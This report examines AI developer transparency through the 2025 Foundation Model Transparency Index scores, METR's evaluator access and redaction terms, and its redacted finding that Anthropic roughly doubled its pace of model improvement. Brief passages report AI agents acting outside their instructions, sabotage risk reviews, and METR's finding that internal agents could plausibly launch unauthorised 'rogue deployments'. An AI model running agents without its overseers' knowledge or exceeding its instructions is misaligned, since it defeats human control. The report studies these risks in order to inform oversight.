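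The 2013 model can't justify withholding a safety method, because it doesn't include one. It treats safety only as the amount of caution a team chooses, and each unit of caution reduces progress by the same amount. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. That is true, but developers would take those precautions anyway, and the race still pressures them to cut back on precautions that take time or reduce performance. A method that reduced those delays or performance losses would weaken the pressure on every developer who had it.

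Fudenberg and Koh come closer to the question because their safety threshold can represent the state of safety research. If the threshold rises faster, firms can pace themselves under the same or a wider range of conditions, and they race under the same or a narrower range. Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety research as given and do not model publication. But if sharing methods speeds up that research, as it does in most sciences, their result favours sharing.

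The 2013 model could still support a case for secrecy, but only if the leader is sure to win and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Under those conditions, if the leader discovers a way to be safe that slows it down less, keeping the discovery secret in effect lengthens its lead, and the longer lead lets it be safer still. If the follower makes the discovery, secrecy leaves the leader without it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser's system also contributes to the danger, both sides invest less in safety and the total risk rises. Several companies already run powerful models at the same time, so a safety method that only one of them has leaves the others' models less safe than they could be.

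Some methods improve both safety and capability, such as training with human feedback, which made models easier to steer and also made them better products. A developer could reasonably withhold such a method if it could show that the gain to rivals' capability outweighed the gain in safety. It could also reasonably withhold details of a safeguard that attackers could use to get around it. But it would need specific evidence in each case, and a general appeal to the dangers of racing does not provide that.

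## The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

AI developers rarely have to justify secrecy item by item, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest thing to an exception. Since 2023, a team of university researchers, most of them at Stanford, has scored AI companies on 100 disclosures about their main general-purpose model. Some companies explain why they won't disclose a given item. In the third and latest edition, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies, which averaged 41 out of 100.

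### How the scoring works

Each of the 100 indicators is a question with a written standard for a sufficient answer. To get the point for training data size, for example, a company must state the size to at least one significant figure, such as 3 trillion tokens of text.

The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks, safeguards and release. The remaining 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use the model, how the company monitors it after release, and what its policies allow.

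In spring 2025 the index's researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven agreed. The researchers wrote reports on six others that they considered too important to leave out, using public documents and an AI agent that looked for anything they had missed. Companies gave various reasons for declining. One said that such transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

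Two researchers scored every answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its scores and could dispute them or supply more information, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Who wrote the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
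| AI21 Labs | 66 | Fell by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | New | Researchers |

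### Did companies become less transparent?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell by 17 points in 2025. Stanford's AI institute announced the results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Transparency has probably declined at most of the companies scored, but the averages overstate the decline.

Most of the drop came from a change in which companies the team scored. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell by only 5 or 6 points. The four newcomers averaged 21.5. The change in who wrote the reports also matters, since Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the seven companies that wrote their own in both years, the average fell by less than 2 points because large gains at IBM and Writer nearly offset losses at the other five.

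The indicators also changed. Of the 100, 9 stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 were new. Many became stricter. A company could once get a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it trained for. Others became easier. A company now has to name only its five largest data sources of each kind, and it can sometimes get a point by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. Wan and colleagues don't estimate the net effect of these changes, so it's unclear how much of the remaining fall reflects companies disclosing less.

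Better evidence comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, but in 2025 it didn't name a provider. AI21 Labs had disclosed that it trained an earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens, along with figures for computing power and energy, but it withheld all of these for its newer model. Meta published a detailed technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. These are only a few examples, but they can't be explained by new questions in the index.

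### What almost nobody discloses

Companies scored worst on the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, with an average of 15%. They averaged 25% on usage data, 26% on computing power and 29% on the effects of their models. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing power they used for training, or what the model cost to build.

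Releasing a model's weights doesn't necessarily make its training data more transparent. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' abilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published adequate results on risks when they released their models. Three companies reported how well their safeguards worked, but none of them gave outsiders the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that good ability scores help sell a product, while a published risk could be used against the company in court.

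### The reasons companies gave

Anthropic gave essentially the same reason for not disclosing information on 27 indicators, that it was proprietary and that secrecy protected "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged not disclosing information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Google sometimes gave a reason specific to the question.

The table counts the reasons the two companies gave in their answers, as published in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* and *Google Transparency Report*. Google's figures cover the upstream indicators and the indicator on the computing power needed to run the model.

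| Company | Reason | Information withheld | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Competitive advantage and intellectual property | Most details of data, computing power, energy, cost and architecture | 27 |
| Anthropic | Security of employees | How its teams are organised | 1 |
| Google | Data poisoning and other attacks | Sources of training data, and outside access to it | 5 |
| Google | Trade secrets and reverse engineering | Computing power for training and running the model | 3 |
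| Google | No standard method of measurement | Energy, carbon and water | 3 |
| Google | Confidential business information | Cost of building the model | 1 |

Google gave no reason for withholding six other upstream items, including the size and language mix of its training data and the length of the training run.

Neither company mentioned copyright in its answers about data, but as with GPT-4, that doesn't rule out lawsuits as a motive for secrecy. Wan and colleagues think lawsuits discourage openness about training data, and they note that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one.

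### Do the reasons hold up?

If a disclosure is dangerous, a similar company that made it should have suffered for it. Anthropic and Google make the best pair for this test, since both sell closed frontier models. Anthropic treated three facts about its data as proprietary: which models generated its synthetic (machine-written) data, what that data was for, and why it filtered its data. Google disclosed all three. It said that Gemini models generated its synthetic data, that some of this data went into safety training, and that it filtered its data for things like quality and privacy.

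There is no public sign that this hurt Google, and it's hard to see how it could have, because rivals would have guessed most of the information. Anthropic could presumably have given equally general answers with almost no harm to itself. This supports the California report's view that companies could disclose more without losing anything, at least for facts this general.

Computing power is a harder case. IBM and Writer disclosed theirs, but IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million and Writer at $7–8 million. Developers of much larger models would learn little from these disclosures, so they are weak evidence of what Google would lose by disclosing its own. DeepSeek, a closer comparison, disclosed its hardware, the length of its final training run and how it divided computing power between teams, all of which Anthropic withheld as proprietary. Meta reported that training Llama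 4 took 7.38 million hours and named the type of chip, so a competitor can roughly estimate the computing power used.

Neither company seems to have suffered for it, but this is weak evidence. A rival that saved months of experiments by reading a disclosure would have no reason to announce it. DeepSeek and Meta also release their weights, so anyone can already inspect the size and design of their models, which leaves the companies with less to protect.

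Google said that a figure for computing power could reveal its approach when combined with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data. But if the danger comes from the combination, Google could publish one of these figures and withhold the others. Its argument does not explain why it withheld the computing power, the number of parameters and the size of the data.

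The argument that attackers could poison a known source by planting corrupted text in it is sound, but it applies only to sources that an attacker can alter and that the developer will use again. It doesn't apply to the total amount of data, because knowing that a dataset contains 15 trillion tokens doesn't help anyone poison it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer all disclosed how much data they used. Google withheld its total but didn't cite poisoning or any other reason for doing so. It is also a little suspicious that Anthropic and Google gave different reasons for withholding the same facts about data sources. Both reasons could be valid, but then we might expect each company to have mentioned both.

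Google is right that environmental figures are hard to compare. Meta reported that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide by one accounting method and zero by another, which counts its clean energy purchases. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave a range of 2 to 300 tons. But the researchers asked only for an estimate to one significant figure and an explanation of the method, and IBM and Writer provided both for energy and water. The lack of a standard is therefore a poor reason to withhold these figures, although it is a good reason not to rank companies by them.

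Anthropic's commercial reason is arguably stronger here, because energy use can reveal computing power. The scoring guide includes an invented example in which a developer divides $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations by $3.74 \times 10^{21}$ operations per megawatt-hour to get about 13,000 megawatt-hours. A competitor who knew the energy use and the type of chip could reverse the calculation. So if the computing power is a legitimate secret, a precise energy figure may have to be secret too.

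Anthropic also had good reasons for keeping some of its risk tests private. It said that some contained information that could be dangerous to publish, and that it didn't want the tests to end up in training data. IBM was the only company to publish a risk test that outsiders could repeat, but that test covered topics like explicit content and discrimination. Publishing it is much safer than publishing questions about biological weapons.

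Google said that it did not publish the code and prompts for its risk tests, although it had pledged at a summit in Seoul to be open about its safety evaluations. The pledge made an exception for disclosures that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (Fortune, 2025). Google did not try to show that this exception applied, though it might well cover some of the tests.

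Security is a more encouraging example. Companies often worry that describing their defences will help thieves, but eight of the 13, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed enough about how they protect their model weights to earn the point. Wan and colleagues think that disclosing this much does little or no harm to security.

### Is it choice or competition?

Wan and colleagues argue from the wide range of scores that transparency is mostly a company's choice. IBM got all 34 upstream points, while Midjourney and Mistral, which are in the same industry, got none.

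I think this is too quick an inference for frontier developers, or at least the data fit another explanation equally well.

The table's five large American developers other than IBM and xAI scored between 31 and 46, and Anthropic and OpenAI each got at most 3 upstream points. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell to businesses that want to know what they are buying, and they aren't competing to train the largest models. Commercial pressure could therefore explain both the openness at the top of the table and the secrecy in the middle.

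The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

### Objections to the index

Every indicator counts for one point, so disclosing water use is worth as much as disclosing the results of risk tests. This makes the total a poor guide to openness about safety, and the ten indicators about risks and safeguards are a better one. Writer's total was far higher than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but on these ten indicators Writer got 4 points while Anthropic and OpenAI each got 7. Google got 3.

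Earning a point also doesn't mean a disclosure is useful. Google earned two points for general remarks about synthetic data, and every company got points for publishing terms of use and a change log. Anthropic got no points for describing its model's basic properties because it disclosed the input and output types but not the size or architecture. It said the researchers should split the question up, which seems fair. Anthropic also objected that naming the sources of licensed data does not necessarily make development more responsible. That is true, but the index measures transparency, and outsiders may want the information for other reasons, such as checking whether a publisher was paid.

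The scores partly depend on how much effort companies put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the rest. Some of this gap reflects a real difference in openness. On six indicators that depend on public material, such as released weights or documentation, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. But that gap is proportionally much smaller, so reporting effort probably accounts for much of the overall difference. The researchers' own searches were also incomplete, as the AI agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company.

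Company reports can be valuable when they make new information public. In 2024, companies used their reports to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

The researchers have some ties to the companies they score. Stanford's institutes have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer, and one of the researchers joined Google in October 2025, after the scores were final. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and say that the partnerships did not affect the results. Readers can check this to some extent because the team publishes each company's answers and the reason for every score, but the answers themselves are harder to check. For example, a company gets the point for computing power by stating a figure and how it measured it, and the team does not audit the figure when scoring.

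## Who decides what outside evaluators may publish

The Transparency Index can score only what companies disclose publicly. Outside evaluators see more, and someone has to decide how much of it they may publish. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR and the companies it evaluates changed the rules for publication several times, not always in METR's favour.

### Commenting on the redactions

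In August 2025 Anthropic sent a small team at METR a draft report on sabotage that covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR got the full text and a version with Anthropic's proposed cuts, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on both the argument and the cuts.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses how much Anthropic redacted from the report, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had removed fairly little, mostly details of how it filtered data and trained its models. METR thought that publishing these details would plausibly have helped competitors and would have done little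 for safety.

One cut did matter, because METR's conclusion depended partly on the evidence Anthropic had removed, which showed that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers what kind of evidence it was (an estimate of the increase in effective computing power that went into Opus 4) but kept the figure secret. Readers of the public report therefore had a second opinion from people who had read the missing passages, which readers of the GPT-4 report did not have.

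Private access also exposed an error. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning traces. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR still had to take a lot on trust, because it could not directly verify the estimate of computing power and had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It also could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assumptions about the model. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing. METR had an "informal understanding" that the company would look only for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone. This worked, but it would give METR little protection in a dispute with Anthropic.

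METR's reviews in early 2026 were less favourable, even though Anthropic had given it access. METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

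### The Frontier Risk Report

METR then did a more ambitious evaluation, published in May as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning traces, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their work was going. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

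METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections in response, but the companies had no right to approve the text. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval.

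METR also acknowledged weaknesses in the arrangement. A company could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left. Suppose METR had examined six companies and found weak monitoring at three of them. If two of those three left, the public report would describe weak monitoring at one company in four, when the true figure was three in six. Even if no company leaves, the option to do so probably makes an evaluator more reluctant to contest a redaction.

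METR has acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced which redactions it contested, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between them. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary good practice, but avoiding comparisons does more harm, because the "race to the top" envisioned in the California report depends on outsiders being able to see which company is behind.

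Readers also had no full list of the redactions. METR flagged a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it did not flag a number of interesting supporting details that the companies removed.

### Promises in September, bargaining in October

From late August 2026, the press reported a series of incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their instructions, and calls for outside scrutiny grew. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee, and he committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what others did. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control" (Reuters, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should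 have "editorial independence". A letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, soon set out conditions for such arrangements (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026).

Reuters reported on 13 October that both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry proprietary information to rivals. To prevent this, the negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew of earlier dealings with the companies, said that the information an evaluator needs to judge the risk can be the same information a company considers crucial intellectual property.

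According to Stan's (2026) summary of the Reuters account, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its work, and that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and what to publish. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

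Reuters also saw a contract that, according to Stan's summary, states that companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If so, some evaluators already had much stronger rights than the two companies were offering in these talks, and at least some companies found the stronger terms workable.

The bargaining did not strictly contradict the September promises. Amodei had promised freedom over "key findings", and a company can keep that promise while removing all the evidence for those findings. But few people who heard "without editorial control" would have expected an argument over whether the company could cut that evidence.

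Anthropic's reply is harder to reconcile with its own agreements. A week after the Reuters story, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. By then, METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for more than a year. Anthropic redacted nothing, even though the review called its risk report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. In practice, then, METR decided what to publish, but it had no guaranteed right to do so.

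### The terms of October 2026

METR's own terms, published on 14 October, allow it to tell readers whether a company has used its right to redact and whether any finding depends significantly on what the company removed.

Anthropic announced its side the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give evaluators deep access. Six METR staff would get company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic would encourage its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

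According to Сизов, Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) correctly led with the fact that Anthropic cannot silence the evaluators, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed, also correctly, that the company can still require cuts.

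METR's later description of the redaction right is broader than Anthropic's. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, the company could redact "any non-public information", which for an evaluator with employee-like access covers nearly everything worth reporting. That assessment may have run under a separate agreement, or the categories may be broader in practice than the word "narrow" suggests.

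| Published | Subject of METR's work | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage report on Opus 4 and 4.1 | Review METR's text for confidential information | No changes |
| May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report, on four companies | Withhold its own non-public information, or leave silently | Companies removed some supporting details |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
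| 5 November 2026 | Speed of AI research at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic's formal power over a review is a poor predictor of what it cut. It cut nothing from the 20 October review, over which it had the most power, but removed a great deal from the November assessment, over which it had less. The subject seems to matter more than the contract. METR based the October review on a risk report alone, whereas the November assessment drew on extensive internal data about the pace of research, which is commercially far more sensitive.

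Newer evaluators get worse terms. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps a right to review and sign off on reports from firms it has not worked with before, while they learn how its models work. A new firm may well misread a result or fail to recognise a secret, but correcting errors does not require the power to approve a report. In May, METR showed the companies a draft as a courtesy and corrected mistakes. Sign-off also has no obvious end date, since Anthropic decides when a firm has learned enough.

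### Could evaluators leak secrets?

The companies' fear is reasonable in principle, because an evaluator who works with several developers may know more of the industry's secrets than almost anyone inside a single company.

METR has a fairly elaborate system to reassure AI companies that it will protect their confidential information. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). For an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know which company made it, and even among themselves they use an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them against confirming that they have no access to a model, since a listener could then work out by elimination which models they can access. It also warns them against betting on public prediction markets on matters they may know about from work.

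This protects companies but leaves the public less informed. METR's staff must not use non-public information to comment on developers, and outside official communications they should avoid general statements, such as saying that no company is close to a given ability. These are often the judgements outsiders would most like to hear from them.

METR has also had two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR's software access to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

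The companies said they feared disloyal evaluators, but neither incident involved one. The incidents show that a small nonprofit holding several companies' secrets is worth attacking. The October arrangement may reduce that danger, because a team working on Anthropic's laptops has less reason to copy material to METR's own systems.

Codenames and silos limit how many people know a secret, but an evaluator who learns it will still remember it when moving to the next company. The proposed ban on simultaneous work addresses this more directly, but it would require many more evaluators. Placing six people at each of four companies would take 24, and METR has about 35 employees in all. Comparing companies would also be harder if nobody had recently seen more than one from the inside.

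Having company staff watch the evaluators seems worse. In 2025 METR wanted to interview Anthropic's employees one to one to check whether the company's answers matched what its staff believed. With a colleague in the room, an employee who thought the company had misled METR would be much less likely to say so. AI companies also constantly lose staff to one another, and those people take years of detailed knowledge with them, so evaluators probably add only a little to the risk of leaks.

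### OpenAI's dismissals

An evaluator learns only what employees feel free to say, so a dispute at OpenAI is relevant here. On 9 October that year, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

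The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts may overlap. Someone whose job includes talking to METR can still give it information that a policy forbids, and a company can enforce a genuine policy most strictly against people who embarrass it. OpenAI has not published enough about what the researchers shared or what the rules said for outsiders to settle the question.

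Largely regardless of who is right, other OpenAI employees now have reason to check with a manager before answering an evaluator's questions. A contract that lets the evaluator publish freely is of little use if employees are too cautious to tell the evaluator anything. OpenAI could limit the damage by writing down what staff may share with evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who shares only that information.

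### Who pays, who chooses and who can end access

In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its own arrangements do not fully meet that standard. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that Anthropic said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. If the sign-off rule for new firms covers Accenture, Anthropic both pays for that evaluation and approves the report.

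METR takes no money from AI companies. It is funded mostly by donations, along with a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it does accept a large number of free tokens from AI companies, the units in which they sell the use of their models. METR needs some of these tokens to run any tests. It also uses them for its own research and engineering, so a company that cut them off would disrupt that work as well as an evaluation.

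Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is plainly not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at RAND, an American research institute, which had received money from Coefficient Giving, whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. He concedes that he can't prove anyone intended the money for METR. He also argues that a staff of 35 cannot supervise a company with thousands of employees.

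His most basic objection concerns authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while METR knows that Anthropic can end its access at any time. A reader of METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report similarly argued that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

Companies also choose who evaluates them. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing. The same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to the organisation that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, apparently METR. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the choice. But a company that can decline one evaluator and invite another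 can, over time, end up with the evaluators it prefers, even if it never edits their reports.

Gyges is right about authority and, for continuous supervision, about numbers. His argument that METR is too close to Anthropic to be honest about it is weaker, because METR has twice published its view that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not serve its purpose. Well before this dispute, METR had also said that it never meant to claim that it audits companies or holds them to account. It cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything and can only tell other people what it found, so its value depends almost entirely on what it may publish.

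### The case for publishing the evidence

Shortly before the October negotiations, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, made the fullest argument about what outside evaluators should publish. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She therefore thinks evaluators should work like scientists and aim for evidence transparency, which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could make the difficult judgements themselves.

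She expects three benefits. Companies would learn from one another, which is difficult now because social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately, and published system cards rarely give enough detail for another company to copy a safety practice. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than company employees do, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators. If two firms both report that a risk is low, but one spent a month inside the company and the other sat through a presentation, readers can see the difference only in the evidence. Companies would then find it harder to hire a lenient evaluator without anyone noticing.

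Letting readers see the evidence is a good answer to much of Gyges's criticism. People who suspect METR of going easy on its friends can then check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, without having to settle who knows whom.

The first benefit also raises the companies' own fears, because disclosures that teach competitors about safety may teach them other things. This is a bigger problem for evidence about the pace of research than for evidence about safeguards. Cotra accepts that redactions for intellectual property will make full transparency impossible. She offers METR's own investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as a fairly good example. METR described its methods but left out the prompts and the code.

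Much therefore depends on how much a company removes. METR may say that a finding rests on redacted evidence, which warns readers to be careful but doesn't help them decide whether the finding is correct. Three weeks after the October terms, in its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had to say that most of the evidence it considered most informative was redacted.

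## METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and it published its assessment on 5 November. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that, until then, most of what the public knew about such speedups had come from the AI companies themselves.

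METR already had doubts about how Anthropic studied the question. When it reviewed the company's February risk report, it found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The autumn assessment looked for this kind of partial speedup, and METR could now use internal records.

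According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a list from METR that also includes forecasts for a future model and measurements from pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more than METR had expected, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

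As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. This was a loss, because Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for companies to slow the improvement of their models, and the check would have been one of the better ways to see whether Anthropic was moving its own resources towards safety. But METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had dropped the check. Under the terms of the Frontier Risk Report in May, a company could have left the whole exercise without readers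 learning of it.

### About twice as fast

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

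The main evidence it could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI, a research group. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, since any single benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. It does this by giving each model an ability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, and finding the values that best fit all the known results. The share of a benchmark's tasks that a model should solve is then

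$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

where $\alpha$ describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should solve half the tasks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests together.

Scores for individual models are imprecise. In Epoch AI's public data, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130.0 and the October version scores 134.3. The interval around the second score runs from 129.9 to 138.7, so the true improvement could have been close to zero. Researchers therefore need many models to measure a trend. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

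| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that it doesn't account for the choice of models, and that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produce the wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

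The choice of models can greatly affect this kind of analysis. When Epoch AI tested whether progress across the industry had sped up, it selected its data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster. Its main conclusions held under all four.

Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturated, which makes the newest scores the hardest to estimate. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a model gains 11 points of ability whether it improves from 50% to 75% on a benchmark or from 97% to 99%. In the second case, the whole gain depends on two tasks in a hundred, so a few badly written questions could create it or wipe it out.

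METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. In that case, the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would inflate their scores and make the lower figure misleading. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, because they would need to know how each company trained its models.

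Private data improved the public estimate in one respect. METR included unreleased models, dating each by when most employees could use it, and Anthropic let METR publish the result. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. He also notes that the newer models make it much less plausible that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then went on at its old pace, which a reader could have argued from the released models alone.

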